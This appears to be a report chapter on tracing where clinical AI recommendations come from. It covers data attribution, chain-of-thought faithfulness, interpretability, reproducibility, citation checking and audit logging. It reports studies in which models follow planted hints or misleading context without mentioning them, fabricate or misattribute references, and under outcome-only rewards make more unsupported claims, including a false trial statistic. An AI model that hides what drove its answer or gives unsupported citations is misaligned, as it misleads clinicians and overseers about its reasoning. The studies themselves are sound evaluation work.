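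*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several attribution methods and report the one that supports their claim. In a lawsuit over a harmful recommendation, both sides would have a motive to do this.

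In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) adjust a trained model to make a given output more or less likely, then look for the training texts whose loss changes most. Their method outperformed earlier ones, but they still call the question of which data most influenced an output "a fundamental open problem". They tested it on models whose training data are known. Most hospitals can't meet this requirement, because a hospital that buys an assistant usually has neither the weights nor the training data. A vendor that builds its product on another company's model may not have them either.

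### Matching the output to training text

A cheaper approach is to search the training data for the words of the answer. The best-known tool for this comes from Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*. Most of them work at the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data of its OLMo models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The tool splits the answer into tokens, which are words or parts of words.
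2. From the start of each word, it looks up the longest run of tokens that also occurs in the training data, using an index of the whole collection.
3. It adjusts the ends of each run so that they do not cut a word in half.
4. It discards any run that lies inside a longer one.

For an answer about the singer Celine Dion, the matches included "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began". Such a match proves that the words were in the training data, which an influence score cannot prove. It is also good evidence of the source when a model has copied a long and unusual passage.

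Matching text does not prove that a document caused the answer. A phrase like "recent surgery is a risk factor for pulmonary embolism" could occur in thousands of documents, and the model might have written it even if any one of them had been missing. A model can also learn something from a document and later put it in other words, leaving nothing to match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) showed this weakness in code. Renaming the variables broke long matches into short fragments that many programs shared, so the true source no longer ranked first. Writing "PE" for "pulmonary embolism" would break up a match in a medical passage in the same way.

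### The model's stated reasons

The reviewer could also ask the assistant why it suggested a clot. Three weeks later, however, this would be a new model call, with no access to the calculations behind the first answer. A better candidate for an explanation is the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that many models write before they answer. It comes from the same call as the suggestion and often reads like a doctor thinking aloud.

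Researchers test whether such reasoning mentions the real cause of an answer by supplying a cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the answer switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's 2025 version of this test, the reasoning mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases for the company's own Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

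Young ran a similar test on 12 models with publicly available weights and got higher rates, from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young used more explicit hints and broader criteria for a mention, and the model may have changed between the two tests. Grading the same answers a second way raised the average across the 12 models from 69.7% to 82.6%. These percentages depend so much on the hints and the grading that a hospital could not use them to estimate how often its own assistant leaves something out.

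The type of hint also made a large difference to how often it appeared in the model's reasoning. A hint about unauthorized access to the answer key appeared 79.4% of the time, compared with 35.5% for a hint that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. The lower rate is concerning because the second hint resembles a normal event in a hospital, where an assistant may read its own earlier suggestion in the chart.

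For the newest models, users see only a summary of the reasoning. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, applied the test to these summaries for models including Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The summaries mentioned wrong hints more often than correct ones. Few examples had correct hints, and these are harder to judge because the model might have reached the right answer without the hint. But if the pattern holds, the reasoning is least informative when a model has followed a colleague's correct note.

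*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. When a hint naming a wrong answer was added, the models gave that answer 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude's mentioned it in 51% of cases.

The team also had each model quote the parts of the question that supported its reasoning, then blanked out one quotation at a time. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, which the team took as a sign that much of the stated reasoning was not driving the answers. This is weaker evidence than the hint test, because a sound diagnosis often rests on several findings. A doctor who suspected a clot from the operation, the heart rate, the oxygen level and the D-dimer would probably still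 suspect one without the heart rate.

Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, tested two kinds of misleading sentence on 8,627 questions. One gave made-up clinical evidence for a wrong answer, and the other only asserted that the wrong answer was correct. For 1,153 of the questions, they then checked whether the visible answer mentioned the planted sentence.

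| Model | Gave the wrong answer after made-up evidence | Gave it after a bare assertion | Visible answer left out the evidence | Visible answer left out the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B (small, open) | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b (large, open) | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion changed more answers and was mentioned less often. Among GPT-5.4's answers that did not mention the assertion, 61% had followed it. The assertion raised GPT-5.4's rate of wrong answers by 71 percentage points when it was attributed to an authority, but by only 4 when it was attributed to the patient.

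The two open models mentioned the planted sentence far more often in their full reasoning than in their visible answers. A second model that read an open model's full reasoning, with guidance on what to look for, caught 78% of the corrupted answers and wrongly flagged 5% of the others. It caught at most 32% from the visible answers alone. This is a strong argument for storing the full reasoning, but companies with leading models generally withhold it.

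Reasoning can also pass on an influence without mentioning it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 cases in which R1-14B had followed the planted sentence but never referred to it in its reasoning. They cut each chain of thought at various points, attached the first part to a copy of the question without the planted sentence, and let the model finish. When the planted sentence contained made-up evidence, the first third of the reasoning was typically enough to make the wrong answer as likely as not. When it was a bare assertion, this took nearly three quarters of the reasoning. A reviewer who read only those chains of thought would see an argument for the wrong answer but not what had prompted it.

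Outside such experiments, nobody knows the true cause, so omissions are harder to prove. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes an earlier study that found contradictions instead, such as a model answering yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes cases where the written steps contain a mistake but the final answer is right, so some of the calculation must have happened outside the text.

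According to research cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), a model's stated reasoning is more dependable when the model cannot do the task without writing out the steps. A long dose calculation might be such a task, but recognizing a textbook case of pulmonary embolism probably is not, because a capable model can name the diagnosis at once and write the reasons afterwards.

### Tracing a diagnosis inside a model

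Researchers can examine a model's internal activity instead of relying on its text. Anthropic researchers did this for a diagnosis by Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave the model the case of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom to ask about. The model answered visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia, which is a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure.

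The team broke the model's activity down into features, patterns that each correspond to a recognizable concept, and mapped which features activated which others. Features for the patient's condition activated features for preeclampsia, although that word was not in the question. Pregnancy contributed most to this activation, followed by blood pressure. The preeclampsia features then activated features for other symptoms of preeclampsia, including visual disturbances. Features for another possible diagnosis, gallbladder disease, were also active.

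They tested this map by suppressing the preeclampsia features. The model's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease. Unlike a written explanation, this change is direct evidence that the preeclampsia features helped cause the original answer.

The researchers call the case a proof of concept. Its symptoms were textbook, and their map covered only part of the model's activity. In another example, the model suggested asking a tired, breathless man about chest pain, and they could not tell whether it was weighing two diagnoses. *Would this change your answer?* evaluated explanations of a small model's behavior and found that interpretability tools did not help. This kind of tracing also requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital seldom has. It can trace an answer back to the patient's pregnancy and blood pressure, but it cannot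 identify the textbook from which the model learned to connect them with preeclampsia.

### Running the model again

A reviewer who can't trace the answer might still hope to reproduce it. One obstacle is sampling, the random element in the choice of words, which can be removed by setting a parameter called temperature to 0. The software then always takes the most likely word, so the same question should produce the same answer every time.

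Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that a language model often does not give the same answer when a request is repeated. The company's researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and more differences followed.

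A model can give different answers to the same question because of rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order of additions can affect the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers for each request. When two words are almost equally likely, the tiny differences that result can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may change too. The answer a doctor sees could therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at the time.

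The two versions of Feynman's birthplace are both correct, and the experiment did not measure how often a diagnosis changes. Most clear-cut diagnoses probably would not change. A close call between pulmonary embolism and pneumonia is more likely to, because a small difference could change which one the model ranks first.

Thinking Machines fixed the problem by rewriting the calculations so that the order of additions stays the same whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the fix made the software slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one, about 60% longer than normal. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar option in SGLang, another program for running language models.

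The fix works only if the hardware and software stay the same, and a hospital that uses a vendor's server controls neither. It also doesn't help when the model version changes, which may partly explain why Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 differed from Anthropic's.

### The comparison with human intuition

Doctors can't trace their intuitions either. A doctor who suspects a clot as soon as she sees the patient could not name the lecture, textbook page or earlier patient behind her suspicion, and she may have put together the reasons she writes in the chart afterwards. This is a good argument against banning a recommendation on the grounds that nobody can link it to a training document, because medicine has never applied that standard to people.

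Prompting a model to imitate clinical reasoning is a weaker answer to the problem that its stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability in medicine*, studied whether models can imitate this reasoning while reaching accurate diagnoses. The familiar form is useful because a doctor can check each step against the patient. But the hint experiments show that a medically plausible explanation can leave out whatever changed the answer, and a fluent model can easily produce such an explanation for a wrong diagnosis too.

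Doctors and models also differ in what happens after a mistake. A doctor may remember something that isn't in the chart, such as how ill the patient looked, and she has to answer for her decision. If she often overlooks clots, it affects her own patients, and her colleagues may notice. A model version with the same fault can make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it.

In one respect, though, a model is easier to examine than a doctor. The doctor can't forget the knee operation and repeat her 14:05 assessment to see whether she would still suspect a clot. But a hospital that has kept the patient's data and still has access to the same model version can delete the operation from the input and rerun the model enough times to separate a real effect from random variation.

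## What citations and retrieved sources prove

Nobody can tell from a model's weights which source an answer came from, so developers often use retrieval to give the model outside sources, such as the two guideline passages in the case of the breathless patient. The model may not have based its answer on the sources it received, and those sources may be wrong for the patient.

### From question to citation

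Most retrieval systems follow the same steps, and an unsupported claim can enter at each one:

1. Software cuts every document in the library into short passages and converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A cut may separate a recommendation from its exceptions, and an outdated guideline stays in the library until somebody removes it.
2. A doctor asks a question. The software may add details from the chart, and it converts the result into a vector too. Abbreviations can send the search astray: Alu and Oluwadare give the example of "MS", which can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve.
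3. The software ranks the passages by how close their vectors are to the question's vector and keeps the top few, often five or ten. If the library has nothing relevant, the nearest passages still come back.
4. The software places these passages in the prompt, the text that the model receives. A passage about a different kind of patient looks much like the others there.
5. The model writes an answer. Its instructions may restrict it to the passages, but its weights still affect every word, so it can add a figure that none of the passages contains.
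6. The model puts passage numbers beside its sentences as it writes, or separate software matches sentences to passages afterwards. Either way, a number can end up beside a sentence that the passage does not support.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for a question *q* and a passage *p* is

cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| × |*p*|)

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (3, 4), a passage at (4, 3) scores (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and a passage at (5, 0) scores 15 / 25 = 0.6. A high score means that two texts are about the same topic. A passage advising against a CT angiogram shares a topic with one recommending it, so the two may rank equally high.

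Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, separate three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation. They point out that a list of references often shows only that the sources exist. Tracing provenance also requires asking whether the model used the source to produce the answer, which is called citation faithfulness.

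### Whether the source exists

*Fabricated citations* reports early estimates that language models invented 30% to 69% of the references they gave on biomedical topics. Fabrication rates vary widely among more recent chatbots. In *Trust, truth and transparency*, Sidhu, Selvamogan and Boddy (2026) put six common surgical questions to nine chatbots in August 2025 and checked all 1,249 references they gave. Five chatbots fabricated none, but DeepSeek's DeepThink fabricated 25% of its references and Grok 3 fabricated 34%. Some fabricated references had plausible titles or made-up Mayo Clinic web addresses.

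In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations in OpenEvidence's answers to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not test whether the references supported the answers.

Software can easily check whether a cited source exists, so developers can fix nonexistent references without fixing any other problem with the citations. In *Citation Hallucination Determines Success*, a step that repaired bad references raised one research system's citation score from 40.0 to 90.9. A reviewer of that paper objected that the step confirmed only that the new references existed, not that they were relevant to the claims beside them.

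### Whether it supports the claim

*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SourceCheckup, a system for measuring on a large scale whether cited sources support a model's statements. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes an earlier version, which generated questions from Mayo Clinic patient pages, articles for doctors and a Reddit medical forum. The system then split each model's answer into single statements and used GPT-4 to compare each statement with the sources in that answer. A statement counted as supported if any of those sources backed it, even one cited beside a different sentence.

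To test GPT-4 as a checker, doctors judged hundreds of statements. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but the two rates aren't quite comparable. A consensus reduces the effect of individual mistakes, so a single doctor would probably also agree with it more often than with a colleague.

The 2025 study covered seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one. In the 2024 version, the four models without web search did worse than the one that had it. Only about 10% of Gemini Pro's answers were fully supported.

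If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7⁵). Just over half of GPT-4o's answers with web search were fully supported, so the unsupported statements probably cluster in certain answers. A doctor who finds one bad citation therefore has reason to distrust the others in the same answer.

Many failures are hard to spot. One answer recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, an older type that sends current in one direction. The source it cited covered only the newer biphasic type, which uses less current.

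These models are now old, but a newer experiment suggests why the problem persists. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a small open model to search guidelines, a medical database and PubMed, the main index of medical papers, then answer exam questions and cite a passage for each claim. After learning from example answers, the model got 69.6% of questions right, and 16.5% of its claims had no citation or cited a passage that did not support them. The team then trained it further, rewarding only correct final answers. Accuracy rose to 74.6%, but the share of uncited or unsupported claims rose to 31.8%. The reward was the same whether or not the model relied on the evidence, and answering from its weights took less work.

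Their remedy was to withhold the reward for a correct answer unless every claim had support. Leaving out two small terms that concern the searches, the new reward was

reward = correct × gate + 0.5 × support

A separate model estimates the probability that each claim follows from the passage it cites. If every claim scores above 0.7, the gate is 1 and the support term is the average score. Otherwise, the gate is 0 and the support term is −0.5. A correct answer with four claims that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 earns 1 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 1.425. If one of those claims scores 0.2 instead, the reward falls to 0.5 × −0.5 = −0.25, although the final answer is correct.

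With this reward, the share of uncited or unsupported claims fell to 4.7%, and accuracy was 75.1%. The share was 8.8% for GPT-4o with the same search tools. Two doctors who checked 300 cited claims found a similar difference between the two training methods. Chen and colleagues call this share the "fabrication rate", but it also counts true statements without citations.

A correct recommendation can come with false evidence. One of their examples was a question about a 62-year-old man with diabetes and a previous heart attack. The model trained only on outcomes chose the right drugs, but wrote that one of them had cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in a trial. The trial had found a 14% reduction in those events, and the 38% reduction was in cardiovascular deaths. The model had never retrieved the trial report.

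There is less evidence on whether sources support the answers from tools that clinicians use. *Article of Interest* (2026), a notice from the librarians' association WHSLA, reports that five researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison ran questions about drug treatment through OpenEvidence and found that it summarized some sources inaccurately. Broader comparisons conflict. iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*, a vendor's blog post, describes two studies. General models beat OpenEvidence in one from NYU Langone, while OpenEvidence did better in the other, which used 620 real queries and 149 doctors as graders, including on source quality and verifiability. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) acknowledges that those queries came from OpenEvidence's users and that the company supplied the data. A doctor's rating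 of how verifiable an answer looks is also weaker evidence than a check of each claim against its source.

### Whether it fits the patient

A source can support a sentence and still be a poor basis for treating a particular patient, because it may be unreliable, out of date or about different people. Sidhu and his colleagues had three clinicians rate the quality of each reference given by nine chatbots from 1 to 5. ChatGPT-5 averaged 2.39 and cited Wikipedia 11 times in six answers, while its "Think" version averaged about 4.5. Most of the references came from the US or UK.

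Location matters because guidelines are written for settings with certain equipment, drugs and patients. A guideline that relies on a CT scanner, for example, is of little use to a clinic without one. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries, including Kenya, Oman and Uruguay, asked OpenEvidence about ten common conditions. They rated about 88% of the searches as completely or almost entirely accurate, but searches from the US fitted management guidelines better than those from elsewhere.

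Citations of a patient's own chart can fail in a similar way. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that investigate health records, counts a claim as supported only if the cited entry belongs to the right patient and hospital visit and fits the claim's timing. If the breathless patient had a high D-dimer last year, that result would not be evidence of a clot today.

Models can learn to match evidence to patients, but progress so far is limited. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) rewarded small models at each step for judging whether evidence was relevant and applying it to the case. Accuracy was 5.8 points higher on average than when they rewarded only correct answers. But the larger of their two models scored only 41.4 out of 100 for applying evidence.

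### Whether the model used it

A doctor can read a cited source to check whether it exists, supports the model's answer and applies to the patient. Finding out whether the model used the source requires changing it and seeing whether the answer changes.

Chen and colleagues replaced all the retrieved passages with passages fetched for unrelated questions. Accuracy fell from 74.6% to 69.4% for the model trained only on outcomes, so it had mostly been answering from its weights while displaying citations. The model trained with the gate fell from 75.1% to 58.5%. These drops are approximate because the scores with the correct passages match the models' averages on four full exams, while the scores with unrelated passages come from a sample of 800 questions.

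The result describes how a model generally behaves, so it can't show whether the model used a particular citation in a particular answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their training can enforce that cited sources support an answer, but not that those sources influenced it.

### The provenance gap

Ahmed and colleagues argue in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* that language models can't solve the citation problem themselves. They tested models on 36 invented cases about three pairs of easily confused nerve and muscle diseases. When they didn't ask for citations, none of the four models tested returned a relevant PubMed identifier, the number that PubMed assigns to each paper. When they told three models to cite an identifier for every claim, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 577. About 94% belonged to real papers, but only 15.3% to papers about neuromuscular disease. The other two models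 did worse.

PubMed has tens of millions of records, so an invented PubMed ID in the right range often belongs to some paper. A doctor who checked only that each paper existed would have accepted nearly all of these citations. The team judged relevance by title keywords, which may have missed some relevant papers, but this is unlikely to explain such a low figure.

They define the provenance gap as

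gap = coverage − (traceability × reliability)

Coverage is the share of expected clinical points that an answer includes, traceability is the share of its claims that have a verifiable identifier, and reliability is a score for the quality of those citations. A negative gap counts as zero. GPT-4.1 on its own covered 74.3% of the points and cited nothing verifiable, so its gap was 0.743. A weakness of this measure is that a blank answer would have a perfect gap of zero.

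The team's own system, HEG-TKG, uses a knowledge graph, a network of facts joined by labelled links. One link might connect steroids to delayed loss of walking in Duchenne muscular dystrophy. People and software took some links from reference works, and language models extracted the rest from PubMed abstracts, with an identifier and a quotation for each. When a question arrives, software fetches the relevant links and GPT-4.1 writes an answer from them. The system halved the gap to 0.366, with similar coverage. On a five-point scale for verifiability, three neurologists rated its answers 0.67 to 1.65 points higher than GPT-4.1's unaided answers.

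Two of the paper's main figures are weaker than they seem. In a check of 200 claims, the paper reports 99% "claim-support agreement", which means that the cited abstract did not contradict the claim, but only 53% followed from the abstract. The paper also describes the answers as 100% verifiable, although only 37% of claims had a citation. For the rest, the system stores a list of all the evidence it fetched, which averaged about 200 papers per case.

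Another experiment by the team suggests that some claims did not come from the retrieved evidence. The team planted 15 false statements in the evidence, and GPT-4.1 still gave the correct answer in 12 cases. In those cases the model overrode the text in its prompt, so a log of the retrieved evidence would have pointed to the wrong origin. In two cases the model followed the false statement. One was that steroids make Duchenne muscular dystrophy worse, when they are standard treatment for it.

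The results show that models can't reliably recall identifiers from their weights. They don't show that language models can't close the gap, because none of the models could search PubMed. The team also tested ordinary retrieval with the same source material but removed the citation details from the passages, so GPT-4.1 had no identifiers to copy and its score of zero was almost inevitable. A fairer test would have left the identifier on each passage. DeepRare, a system that searches for evidence as it works, has a reference accuracy of about 95% according to the paper itself. However, it sometimes invents web addresses and may find different sources each time.

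The team's experiment with AI judges supports the same conclusion. Three language models at first gave all three systems similar verifiability scores, between 4.3 and 4.6 out of 5. When the judges received the results of a PubMed search, they lowered the scores of the two systems without citations to about 1.4. The judges had lacked access to PubMed, which a developer can provide without a knowledge graph.

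### Scoring one answer

Suppose the doctor in the emergency department had also typed the patient's findings into an evidence tool and received a four-sentence answer with three citations. An investigator later reads the sources, then removes one at a time and reruns the question several times to see whether the sentence citing that source changes.

| Sentence | Cited source | Exists? | Supports the sentence? | Fits this patient? | Did the model use it? |
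|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent surgery raises the risk of pulmonary embolism. | Current guideline | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not shown; the sentence stays the same without it |
| A high D-dimer confirms a clot. | Review article | Yes | No; it lists surgery as another cause of a high result | Yes; it covers patients after surgery | Yes; the sentence disappears without it |
| CT angiography is the next test. | Old guideline | Yes | Yes | No; a new edition has replaced it | Yes; the sentence names another scan without it |
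| Her heart rate and oxygen level also fit a clot. | None | – | – | – | – |

All three sources exist, so this answer would get a perfect score in a study like Lotan's. SourceCheckup would find two of the four statements unsupported. Chen's measure would give a fabrication rate of 50%, although the sentence about the patient's heart rate and oxygen is true. The D-dimer sentence is the most dangerous because it cites a real source on the right subject, which the model used but got wrong.

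### The cost of a source for every claim

A hospital could require its assistant to show only claims that have a checked source. The argument is strongest for numbers, because a reader could not have caught the false 38% without the trial report. Chen's results suggest the rule need not reduce accuracy on exam questions. In simulated patient consultations, the model trained with the gate scored 13.2 points higher on a 100-point safety scale than the one trained only on outcomes. Chatbots also have room to refuse more often. Epocrates, a medical reference service, describes a test in which they declined only 2 of 250 health prompts.

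Training with the gate lowered accuracy when retrieval found nothing. When Chen and colleagues replaced every passage with a note that the search had found no relevant information, the model trained with the gate answered 54.6% of questions correctly, compared with 67.8% for the model trained only on outcomes. A doctor with an unusual case and few relevant sources might therefore get more correct answers from the model trained only on outcomes, even though its citations are worse. Doubling the weight on support also led to more hedged answers and reduced accuracy by about one percentage point.

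A strict rule that an assistant may show only what a source states would also remove sound advice that no single source contains. For example, if a drug label advises against a drug when a patient's kidney function is below 30, a model might infer that a patient with a score of 72 needs no change in dose. Doctors accepted 82% of borderline inferences like this one, while the AI checker accepted 68%. Much of diagnosis consists of such inferences, since no paper is about a particular 58-year-old woman with her exact findings. Under the strict rule, the assistant could only repeat guidelines, and the doctor would have to work out how they apply.

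Checking citations also takes time. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that a typical answer in their study contained 28 claims and would take 70 minutes to verify by hand. Their system would save 50% to 64% of that time, but the remaining 25 minutes or more is still longer than many consultations. US rules on decision support depend partly on whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation, and few could do so if it took that long. A link to a whole paper may not be enough to check a claim. *A Knowledge Graph–Enhanced Question-Answering System for Chinese Patent Medicines in Pediatric Influenza* describes a small test of another system in which all five doctors found the cited publications, but one could not find the relevant passage.

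A more practical rule would depend on the type of claim. Doses, thresholds, statistics and statements about what a guideline recommends would each need a link to the exact passage, and a person or program would have to check that passage before the doctor sees the answer. An inference would need to be labeled as one, with sources for the facts it combines. The sentence about the patient's heart rate and oxygen could then stay in the answer, with links to the two chart entries and a label showing that the tool inferred the connection to a clot.

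## What to record for each recommendation

An investigator can check a citation only while the answer, the cited passages and the model version still exist. In the pulmonary embolism case, the colleague asks about the suggestion three weeks later, and anything not stored at 14:05 may be gone by then. The MedLog protocol from Noori and colleagues specifies what to store, with one nine-field record for each model call.

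### The nine fields of a MedLog record

- **Header:** an identifier for the event, the time of the model call, the time the software fetched the inputs, and the server involved. This establishes when and where the suggestion arose. Without it, an investigator can't match the suggestion to the chart as it then stood, to the vendor's list of updates or to the audit log.
- **Model:** the exact model and version, any databases it searched, and a link to its model card, a standard description of a model's purpose, test results and limits. If this is missing, the hospital can't tell whether a fault lay in a version the vendor has since replaced or in one that is still running.
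- **User:** at minimum the program that made the call, and where possible the chain of people and programs behind it. This answers who asked. Without the chain, a question that the doctor typed looks the same as an alert that nobody requested.
- **Target:** the patient the output is about or, in administrative work, the insurance claim. The field is optional because some outputs aren't about anyone in particular. For diagnoses it is essential, since a hospital might otherwise learn that a faulty version had made 4,000 suggestions but not which patients to call back.
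- **Inputs:** the values given to a risk model, or the instructions and chart text given to a language model. For large files such as scans, an identifier is enough if it leads back to the file. This field answers what the model had to go on. Without it, a later correction to the chart may hide what the assistant read.
- **Artifacts:** what the system fetched or produced along the way, such as retrieved passages, reasoning text, confidence scores and messages between agents. If a model has a memory that persists between calls, a snapshot of it belongs here too, because the same version may behave differently with a different memory. Without this field, nobody can check which guideline passages the model received.
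- **Outputs:** the text, score or image meant for the clinician or patient. This answers what the doctor could have known. Without it, a reviewer can't tell whether the screen left out an alternative such as pneumonia.
- **Outcomes:** what clinicians did next and what happened to the patient. A hospital that lacks this information can count its assistant's suggestions but can't find out how many were right.
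- **Feedback:** ratings or comments from users. These can explain why a doctor disagreed. A bare rejection looks the same whether the suggestion was wrong, came too late or repeated what the doctor already knew.

The outcomes field is the hardest to fill in properly. If a doctor orders a scan four minutes after a suggestion appears, she may still have decided on it before she read the screen. Noori and colleagues therefore recommend recording how strong each link is. A doctor's statement that she acted on the suggestion is better evidence than the timing of her order.

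### How a record grows

Some of the nine fields can't be filled in when the model starts, so the software builds each record from a series of messages. The *MedLog API Specification*, an early technical draft from Zitnik Lab, the Harvard group behind the protocol, defines five types of message: the start of a call, an artifact, content shown to a person, an outcome, and feedback. The start message contains the header, model, user, target and inputs.

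In the case, the start message would go out at 14:05, just before the model begins its answer. Messages with the retrieved guideline passages and the displayed suggestion would follow within seconds. The doctor's order would be recorded as an outcome at 14:09, and the negative scan as another outcome later that day. Three weeks later, the colleague could add a comment as feedback. Each message is write-once, so a correction has to be a new message that leaves the old one in place.

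Sending the first message before the model finishes leaves a record even if the model fails. The doctor may see an empty screen whether the model crashed or found nothing to suggest. In the log, a crash would leave a start message with no output after it, and a hospital could count such cases automatically. The early message also records the inputs before anyone changes the chart. Noori and colleagues add that logging should not delay the answer, so the software should send these messages in the background.

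Two more identifiers link the steps of an agent. The run identifier is the same for every event in one piece of work. The parent identifier points to the event that a new one expands on. For the earlier example of a triage agent, a summarising agent and a risk model, the log might look like this:

| Event | What happens | Run | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | The triage agent starts when a nurse saves a form | R7 | None |
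| E2 | The summarising agent starts | R7 | E1 |
| E3 | The risk model starts | R7 | E2 |
| E4 | The risk model returns 27% | R7 | E3 |
| E5 | The triage agent shows the doctor a suggestion | R7 | E1 |

An investigator can trace the risk score at E4 through its parent links to E3, E2 and finally E1, where the user field identifies the nurse. These links show which step started which, but not whether the suggestion at E5 relied on the 27% score. Even showing that the triage agent received the score would require its later model call to list E4 as an input.

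In the current draft of the specification, the run identifier is optional and the parent identifier may be blank. A vendor could therefore follow the draft and still leave an agent's steps unconnected. A hospital that buys an agent should require both identifiers in the contract. Noori and colleagues leave a demonstration of MedLog on agents to future work.

### The same facts in the patient's chart

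A MedLog record is in the hospital's log, where the next doctor is unlikely to look, so some of its facts also need to be in the chart to accompany the data to other departments and hospitals. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* explains how to do this with existing FHIR resources. HL7 put the guide to a member ballot in January 2026. By late November it had a revised build labelled version 1.0.0, but still marked it as not an authorized publication, so details could change. Some developers have not waited for an authorized version. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) lists an August walkthrough of the guide that included a live rollout in German outpatient care.

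The simplest part of the guide is a label, the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"), which goes in the metadata block at the top of a resource. Every type of resource has this block, so a program can check for the label in the same way whether the resource is a blood result or a care plan.

The label can also mark a single element. Suppose a radiologist writes a report and an AI tool adds only the diagnostic code. The software attaches AIAST to that code and puts a second marker at the top of the report so that other programs can detect that it contains labels. A program that must avoid AI-written data can drop the code and keep the radiologist's findings.

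The meaning of the label at the top has changed since the ballot. In the January version, it indicated that AI had influenced the whole resource. In the November build, HL7 requires it on every resource that AI has influenced, even if the AI produced only one element. A hospital that reads the new label by the old rule would mistake the radiologist's entire report for AI output. The label was still optional in a July build of the guide because HL7 thought it might have adverse effects in some uses.

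AIAST leaves out nearly everything else an investigator would want. It doesn't identify the model or describe how much the AI contributed, and the label can be the same whether a clinician reviewed the diagnosis or nobody read it. HL7 experimented with extra codes to add this kind of context but removed them after the ballot.

A missing label is only weak evidence that AI was not used, because the guide covers how to declare the use of AI, not how to detect it. The system that produces the data has to add the label. If a doctor copies a chatbot's answer from her phone into a note, the health-record software has no way to detect that the note needs the AIAST label.

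The details go in a Provenance resource, which is linked to the labelled data. It has a place for each of these facts:

- the resource or element that the AI created or changed;
- when this happened;
- the AI system, any person who checked its work, and anyone else involved;
- the prompt, the chart entries and any guidelines that the AI received.

HL7's full example is a Provenance resource for two AI outputs, the interpretation of a laboratory result and a follow-up care plan. It lists the AI as author and a human as verifier, so it can record the information about review that the label omits. A hospital still needs a policy on what counts as verification. That policy would determine whether the doctor in the case, who clicked to accept a suggestion within four minutes, was a verifier or only a recipient.

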